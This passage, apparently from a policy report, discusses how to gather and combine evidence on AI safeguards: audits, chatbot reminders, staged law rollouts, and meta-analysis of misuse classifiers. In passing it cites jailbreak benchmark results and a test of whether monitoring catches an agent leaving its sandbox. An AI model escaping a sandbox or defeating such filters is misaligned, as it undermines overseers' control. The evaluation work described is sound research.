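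*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. Companies disclose how they manage risks, and government bodies check their claims, so that lawmakers can write better rules later. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell recommended this approach in the debate over acting early. Whether it works depends on how much detail companies must disclose and whether anyone has the staff to check it.

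The federal government has chosen self-regulation. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026, which includes independent audits and internal controls. The first deadlines followed in December. Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* reports that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, when an independent board committee should also meet to review compliance.

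These deadlines concern staff, contracts and plans, so a company can meet all of them without any evidence that its safeguards work. The audits could still produce such evidence if the companies ask for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate, and an auditor with enough access could check those claims.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues that companies should report safety test results for each model from both before and after they add safeguards, because either result alone can mislead. If a model with safeguards gives harmful replies to 2% of test requests, the safeguards may have reduced the rate from 40%, or it may have been 2% from the start. Companies rarely run both tests, although doing so would cost them little because they already have both versions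 of the model.

### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

New York State requires AI companions, which are chatbots designed for friendship or emotional support, to remind people at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California's SB 243 requires a similar reminder, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are under 18.

It is unclear whether these reminders help. Ibrahim and colleagues tested warnings on a flattering chatbot and found that a notice that it was AI had no reliable effect on how people saw their conflict. One likely reason is that people already knew it was AI. Gallegos and colleagues tested a label on AI-written messages and found that it made almost no difference either.

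The reminders could also do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who might judge them, so a reminder could encourage them to rely on it more. Someone who is lonely or thinking about suicide might feel rejected when the chatbot interrupts to stress that it isn't human. Both harms are plausible, but the chatbot trial couldn't detect them because it didn't measure loneliness, distress or dependence.

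A company could run a trial fairly easily by varying the wording and timing of reminders for randomly chosen adults outside New York, with their consent. The company should measure how people feel a few weeks later as well as how long they use the chatbot. Shorter use would be a good sign if people spent the time with friends, but not if they had lost their only source of support.

### How to measure the effect of a law

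When a law applies to everyone on the same day, researchers have no comparison group. A government can create one by introducing the law in stages, with a lottery to decide who goes first. For example, a city could require audits of hiring software at half of its large employers this year and at the rest next year. Researchers could then send matched fictitious applications to all of them and count how many interviews women get for every 100 that equally qualified men get.

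| | Before the law | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half (law applies from year 1) | 80 | 88 | 90 |
| Second half (law applies from year 2) | 80 | 84 | 90 |

In the first year, the number of interviews rises by 8 where the law applies and by 4 where it doesn't, so the law adds an estimated 4. In the second year, employers newly under the law gain 6 and those already under it gain 2, which again gives an estimate of 4. The second estimate is less reliable because both groups are now under the law. If audits take two years to have their full effect, part of the first group's second-year gain also comes from the law, and subtracting it underestimates the law's effect.

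New York could still choose at random which employers to inspect first under Local Law 144, though it is too late to introduce the law in stages. With enough employers, random selection would show whether enforcement makes employers publish audits and whether it makes hiring fairer. The city has too few inspectors to visit every employer at once, so a lottery would be at least as fair as waiting for complaints.

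When a law applies only above or below a threshold, researchers can compare people or companies just on either side of it, who should be nearly alike in other ways. This is called a regression discontinuity design. For example, California's rule on reminders applies only to users under 18. Suppose users about to turn 18 spend 64 minutes a day with an AI companion and users who have just turned 18 spend 70. The rule may then have cut use by about 6 minutes a day at that age.

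This estimate could be wrong if something else changes at 18, such as a company's other protections for children. Many users also give a false age, and those who claim to be 18 to avoid restrictions may be heavier users. Researchers can check for this by looking for a jump in the number of users who say they are just over 18. Even a sound result would apply only to people of about that age, so it wouldn't show how reminders affect lonely adults in general.

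Thresholds are less useful for laws on frontier developers. SB 53's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but only a few companies that train frontier models have revenue near that amount. Comparing states doesn't help much either. *Trust but Verify* notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but the same companies sell the same models in all three states. If they had already changed their practices to comply with California's law, a later law elsewhere would appear to have no effect.

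A staggered start has the same problem of small numbers. If three of the six companies in the US accord were chosen by lottery to have their audits first, and all three then did better than the other three, the result would still be weak evidence. There are only 20 ways to choose three companies out of six, so the lottery would produce this result one time in 20 even if audits had no effect.

The companies could avoid this problem by staggering the audits internally. An auditor can't examine every product and research team at once, so a lottery could decide which teams go first. Before the auditor reaches the rest, an independent tester gives all the teams the same surprise test, such as whether their monitoring detects an AI agent that tries to leave its sandbox. If 40% of unaudited teams fail and the audits halve that rate, the study needs about 80 teams in each group for an 80% chance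 of detecting the difference. Six companies together might have enough teams. Teams that hear about the audit from colleagues may improve before their turn, which would make the audits look less effective than they are.

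## How to review and combine the evidence

One trial or audit is rarely enough to show whether a safety measure works, so policymakers need a fair way to combine studies. In a systematic review, researchers combine studies under rules they set before seeing the results, as in the Campbell review of counter-terrorism. A review of whether misuse classifiers reduce harmful assistance would follow the same steps, but the evidence on AI would complicate nearly all of them.

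### The question and the protocol

Medical reviewers define a question by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome, a format that Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) explain in a guide for the *BMJ*. "Do misuse classifiers work?" is too vague to answer, so the table gives a more precise version.

| Part of the question | Misuse classifiers |
|---|---|
| Population | People who try to get help with serious crimes from a public chatbot |
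| Measure | A classifier that checks requests or replies and blocks dangerous ones |
| Comparison | The same model without the classifier |
| Outcomes | Attacks and injuries; success at a harmful task; harmful replies; legitimate requests refused |

The last outcome is a drawback of the measure. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) argues that stricter filters reduce risk but also block more legitimate requests. Reviewers who looked only at the benefits would rate a filter that blocked everything as the best.

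Reviewers write their decisions into a protocol and publish it before they start. Otherwise they could, even without meaning to, choose rules that exclude studies they dislike. The protocol should say, for example, whether to include a study like *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), which measured whether a model delivered a reply to a harmful request, not whether the reply gave harmful help. It should also say how old a model can be and how many times testers can try each request.

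### Finding the studies

Reviewers search several databases and record the exact search terms so that others can repeat the search. For AI, they need to look beyond journals, because researchers release much of their work as preprints and companies publish tests in their own reports. Reviewers can include these sources and check whether doing so changes the answer. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, gives results for all its studies and for the peer-reviewed ones alone. If a study appears as both a preprint and a journal article, reviewers should count it only once.

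Next, reviewers screen the titles and abstracts, then read the studies that look relevant. Ideally, two people do this independently, because one person will overlook some studies and misjudge others. Reviews of AI research don't always meet this standard. For *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI risks to young people, one author screened 735 records and consulted a colleague only on borderline cases.

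AI tools can reduce the work of screening studies. According to *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis*, they generally picked out 88% to 96% of the relevant studies, missing about two to six of every 50. The tools were less reliable at copying results out of studies, and sometimes invented figures. Newer models may do better, but a person should still check the numbers that go into an average.

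Unpublished studies are the hardest to find. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened to 74 antidepressant trials that companies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration.

| Regulator's view of the result | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

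Of the 51 published trials, 48 (94%) appeared to have positive results, but the true share across all trials was 51%. Researchers could work this out because the regulator had a list of every trial. No comparable register of AI safeguard tests seems to exist, so reviewers can't tell how many filters failed before a company announced one that passed.

### Judging each study

Reviewers then assess each study's risk of bias, which is the risk that flaws in its design or conduct have distorted the result. For a randomised trial, they check how the researchers assigned people to groups, whether the people scoring the results knew who was in which group, and how many results are missing.

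Tests of AI systems have the same weaknesses in unfamiliar forms. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compared medical answers from models with and without access to clinical guidelines. The experts who scored the answers could tell which ones came from models with access, so the study relied mainly on measures that didn't depend on the experts' opinions. People grading a misuse filter could likewise recognize its responses if it always uses the same refusal message.

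Missing results can also come from the grader. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which compared several defences against jailbreaks, the AI grader refused to score 240 of 8,003 replies, presumably because their content was so harmful. The attack had succeeded in most of these. Counting them as safe would have underestimated the attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each defence.

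Many of the available studies will come from developers testing their own products. Reviewers can include these and compare the results of studies at high and low risk of bias, as Guyatt and colleagues advise. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, for example, three trials at low risk of bias found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1.0 day on average, while six trials at high risk found a reduction of 4.4 days. The reviewers based their conclusion on the three trials at low risk of bias.

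Similarly, if independent tests find that a filter blocks far less than its developer reported, reviewers should use the independent results. If the results agree, reviewers can use both, because a study with a high risk of bias may still be accurate. If there are too few independent tests for a useful comparison, reviewers should include the developer's results but have less confidence in the conclusion.

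### When to average the results

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies into a weighted average, as the Campbell review did for counter-terrorism measures. The average is useful only if the studies measured much the same thing.

AI researchers often use incompatible measures. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored attacks written in languages that are rare in models' training data. The attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without certain refusal phrases counted as harmful, but only 2.7% of the time when an AI grader judged whether the replies were harmful. Averaging the two rates would give about 49%, which doesn't describe either kind of success.

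The format of a test can also affect how models compare. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI's o1 and o3 models both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. In a harder version, where they had to find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reviewer who had only the first version's results would wrongly conclude that o3, the newer model, was no better at virology than o1.

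Averaging different outcomes can also make a measure look more useful than it is. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial of chatbot warnings, the explicit warnings lowered people's opinions of the chatbot but had no reliable effect on how they saw their own conflict. Averaging all these results would make the warnings appear slightly beneficial.

Even with a shared measure, an average can hide large differences. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* used about 10 million replies to test a way of making models less likely to follow dangerous medical instructions.

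| Source of the cases | Harmful replies without the measure | Harmful replies with it | Reduction in points | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written vignettes | 10.6% | 7.2% | 3.4 | 32% |
| Real-world data | 46.6% | 24.5% | 22.1 | 47% |
| All replies | 16.6% | 10.1% | 6.5 | 39% |

The overall reduction has a 95% interval of 6.4 to 6.5 points, which is narrow enough to rule out chance as an important source of error. But about five-sixths of the replies came from the vignettes, and if both sources had counted equally, the reduction would have been nearly 13 points. The interval doesn't show which figure applies to a hospital.

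The relative reductions vary less than the reductions in points, as is common in medicine. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health care, therefore generally advises reviewers to average relative effects, then convert the result into the number of people affected.

When studies don't differ too much, reviewers can use a random-effects meta-analysis, which assumes that the true effect varies from one setting to another. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, recommend showing this variation with a prediction interval. Suppose ten tests of different filters find that they reduce harmful replies by 60% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 71%. A company choosing a filter needs the prediction interval for the next filter, which could run from an 88% reduction to a 35% increase if the filters vary a lot.

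If the studies are too different to combine, reviewers should describe them separately. They shouldn't just count how many found a benefit, because that gives a tiny study with a generous scoring rule the same weight as a large, careful one.

Unlike medical reviewers, AI researchers can instead rerun all the safeguards on the same tests. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes several studies that did this. One tried 19 attacks on nine defences, another tried nine attacks on nine defences, and neither found a defence that was best against every attack. Rerunning the tests also avoids relying on old results for models that companies have since replaced, as long as researchers can get access to the safeguards.

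### Rating how certain the conclusion is

Reviewers in medicine usually rate their confidence in each result with GRADE, a system that more than 100 organisations have adopted. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method for Cochrane reviewers, who rate the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies of a measure's effects usually starts at low. Reviewers then look for reasons to lower the rating.

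| Reason to lower the rating | Example for misuse classifiers |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Developers score their own filters and know which replies came from the protected model |
| Inconsistency | A filter blocks far more requests in one test than in another, with no clear explanation |
| Indirectness | The tests used an older model, or counted harmful replies instead of attacks |
| Imprecision | Only eight people used each version of the model |
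| Publication bias | Nearly all the tests are small, and the companies selling the filters ran them |

A serious problem usually lowers the evidence rating by one level, and a very serious one by two. Evidence from studies with no comparison group nearly always ends up rated "very low".

Reviewers can also raise the rating of evidence that didn't come from randomised trials if the effect is very large, if more of the measure produces more of the effect, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect. As a rough guide, a measure that at least halves a risk can gain one level, and one that cuts it by more than 80% can gain two. The studies must have no other serious weaknesses, so a company couldn't use a dramatic result to make up for a badly designed test.

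GRADE has no standard starting rating for tests that run identical copies of a model with and without a filter. Because the copies are the same before the filter is added, it seems reasonable to start the evidence at high certainty when the outcome is the model's replies.

To see how the ratings work, suppose a review of misuse classifiers found these invented studies. In two randomised trials, 240 vetted volunteers tried to plan a harmful task, half with a filtered model and half with an unfiltered one. Eight tests, six of them by developers, ran requests through a model with and without a filter. One company left its filter off for half of 200,000 randomly chosen accounts and checked one legitimate request from each.

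| Outcome | Without the filter | With the filter | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks and injuries | Unknown | Unknown | None | Not rated |
| People who write a workable plan | 300 per 1,000 | 150 per 1,000 (90 to 249) | 2 trials | Low |
| Harmful replies | Varies by test | 20% to 95% fewer | 8 tests | Very low |
| Legitimate requests refused | 20 per 1,000 | 25 per 1,000 (24 to 26) | 1 experiment | Moderate |

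The evidence on plans starts with a high rating. It loses one level for indirectness, because writing a plan differs from carrying out an attack. It loses another for imprecision, because only 54 people wrote a workable plan, and Cochrane's guidance mentions 400 events as a rule of thumb for enough data.

The rating for the evidence on harmful replies drops three levels, to very low, because the results vary widely for no clear reason, the tests used old models and artificial requests, and the developers may have kept their failures private. But harmful replies were less common with a filter in all eight tests. The very low rating therefore applies to the size of the reduction, and reviewers could be more confident that the filters reduce harmful replies at all.

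The evidence on refused requests loses only one level, because a single company's users may not be typical. The reviewers could conclude that the filter may halve the share of people who write a workable plan, and that it probably blocks about five more legitimate requests per 1,000. They would then know more about the filter's drawback than about its benefit. This could easily happen in a real review, because refusals are common and companies can count them.

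### The reviews that exist

No published review appears to have estimated how much a technical safeguard reduces harm, or even, across studies, how much it reduces harmful replies. Existing reviews either list safety measures or combine evidence on other questions.

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest list. It takes 831 proposed measures from 13 documents, including proposed legislation, guidance on standards and expert surveys, and sorts nearly all the measures into four categories.

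| Category | Measures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | Audits, monitoring after release |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | Risk management, protection for whistleblowers |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | Incident reports, disclosure of risks |
| Technical and security | 101 | Content filters, protection of model weights |

The list helps anyone planning a review because it shows what there is to evaluate and where people use one name for different things. "Red-teaming", for example, covers many methods. But the counts only show how often documents propose each kind of measure. Saeri and colleagues say they didn't assess how well the measures work, and they suggest a full systematic review as a next step. Many of the documents don't specify which risk a measure should reduce, and reviewers need to know that to choose an outcome.

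*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) has a similar limit. It systematically reviews mainly peer-reviewed research to identify which risks researchers study and which measures they propose.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) comes closer to a review of evidence. It follows PRISMA, a set of rules for what a systematic review should report, such as how many records the researchers found and why they excluded studies. Ulurmak and Kurban screened 2,207 records, read 389 studies and kept 373, on subjects ranging from jailbreaks to flaws in benchmarks. They did not calculate an average effect, because the studies used different tests, attackers and graders.

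That was the right decision for such a broad collection, because an average of 373 studies of different things would have had no clear meaning. However, Ulurmak and Kurban's review doesn't show that pooling is impossible for a narrower question, such as whether one kind of filter reduces harmful replies to one kind of request. They label studies as high, moderate or low confidence, but caution that these labels are not formal ratings of certainty like GRADE's. They leave independent screening by a second person to future updates.

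Some reviews of AI do calculate averages. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments on whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. This is relevant to human oversight, a common safety measure, but the review measured task performance rather than harm prevented. The 2025 persuasion review estimated an effect of AI itself, and the appraisal of loss-of-control research by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues concerned a risk, so neither evaluated a safety measure.

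Labels on AI-generated content may be the best subject for a first meta-analysis of a safety measure, because researchers have already run several randomised experiments on them. Gallegos and colleagues found that labels did not make messages less persuasive, while *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels made content seem less accurate but had limited other effects. Reviewers could average the effects on belief and on perceived accuracy separately. A precise estimate, even one close to zero, would be useful to governments that are about to make labels compulsory.

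### Gap maps and living reviews

Before paying for a full review, a government could commission an evidence gap map, a grid with measures down one side and outcomes across the top. Each cell lists the studies of that measure and outcome, often with a rating of their quality. The example below has only a few studies, and a real map would have many more.

| Measure | What the system does | What people think or do in a study | Harm in real use |
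|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifiers | Anthropic's tests; *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* | Anthropic's planning study | None |
| Filtering training data | O'Brien and colleagues; Rathi and Radford | None | None |
| Labels on AI content | Rijsbosch and colleagues | Gallegos and colleagues; *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* | None |

A full cell in a gap map suggests that a review is worth doing, and an empty one suggests that new studies are needed. For example, an uplift trial with a filtered and an unfiltered model would fill the empty middle cell for training data. A gap map doesn't estimate effects, so a full cell may contain only weak studies or studies that found no benefit.

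*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* brings together some of the evidence on AI risks to young people. It covers the risks, the measures people have used against them and the gaps that remain. Its search found little research on the subject at security conferences, and the review reports this scarcity as a finding.

A gap map or review of AI soon goes out of date. Reviewers can instead publish a living review, which they update as new studies appear. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026) is a living meta-analysis of how generative AI affects the learning of mathematics. One update lowered its estimate of the average effect by only 0.05 standard deviations, but results for misuse classifiers could change much more when attackers find a new jailbreak.

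A living review of classifiers should record which version of the model and filter each study tested. Reviewers could then lower the rating of older results for indirectness, or ask developers to repeat the tests. Reviewers should also set rules in the protocol for when an update changes the conclusion, because if they test for a significant effect every month, they will eventually find one by chance.

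Cost is the main obstacle, because a living review needs continual updating. AI may help here too. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) presents a system of AI agents that carries out meta-analyses, including checks for bias and a written report. Saeri and colleagues had less success using language models to extract safety measures from documents. The models sometimes invented, merged or omitted measures, so people did the extraction instead. Those models are now out of date, but comparing a newer system's output with a manual extraction is still a good way to check it.

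### Evidence that companies can't publish

A company that tests whether its model helps people make a virus has good reasons not to publish the questions and answers. But without them, outside reviewers can't tell whether the test was any good.

One response is to ask for fuller reports. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, including which model version the company tested, which safeguards were on and how uncertain the result is. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the company should show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in its report.

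Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM criteria to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from spring 2025. At least one report fully met eight of the criteria, but none met another seven. For example, none gave a sample question or specified what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. The three assessors had helped write STREAM, though they let the companies challenge the scores. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of the time, so the average report was probably worse.

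STREAM would help a reviewer judge a study, but its 28 criteria cover only how a company reports a test, so a company could meet all of them with a poor test. The first version also leaves out red-teaming and uplift trials, which would provide much of the evidence on misuse classifiers.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) at Oxford go further and tie the strength of a claim to how much others can check. Their paper, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, sort such claims into three tiers.

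| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the authors may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough detail to rerun the test | A full scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Vetted experts, in confidence | A strong but qualified conclusion |
| Restricted | Nobody outside the company | Background information only |

Authors would list every safety claim in their paper and choose a tier for each, and reviewers could reject the choice. Authors would also have to specify which version of the system they tested, under what conditions and with which safeguards. A company with only restricted evidence could still report, for example, that 90 days of monitoring had shown no rise in incidents, but it could not conclude from this that its safeguards are adequate.

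This is a sensible rule for systematic reviewers too. They could include a confidential test if independent experts had examined it and published their verdict, and exclude from the average any test that nobody outside the company had seen. In the classifier example, the six developers' tests might then count for much more or not at all, depending on whether the developers let anyone check them.

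Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that companies can share even the most important tests with vetted reviewers, though critics could object that these tests are too dangerous to share. They point out that the controlled tier doesn't require publication, and that medical ethics boards and security researchers already handle secret material. This reply works for most tests. For the few that a company can't show even to vetted experts, Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that the public will get only a weaker claim.

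Confidential review has its own risks because few people have the expertise, many of those who do have worked with AI companies, and any reviewer could leak confidential material. The proposal would limit the panel to government institute staff and academics with no ties to the companies, exclude anyone who had worked with a paper's authors in the past five years, and require records of who opened which files. These rules would reduce the risks but shrink an already small pool of reviewers. The pilot would cover at most five papers a year.

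A test can be perfectly repeatable and still fail to predict what happens in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree, but argue that a clear description of the test conditions at least lets readers see how they differ from real use.

The most serious objection is that stricter rules could encourage AI companies to bypass NeurIPS and publish safety claims on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies value the prestige of peer review, and that a company's refusal to allow even confidential checks is informative. But prestige helps only with the claims that companies choose to submit. Many claims that matter for a release appear in company reports, which a conference doesn't control. Regulators could apply the same tiers to those reports, and they have more power than a conference to insist on access.
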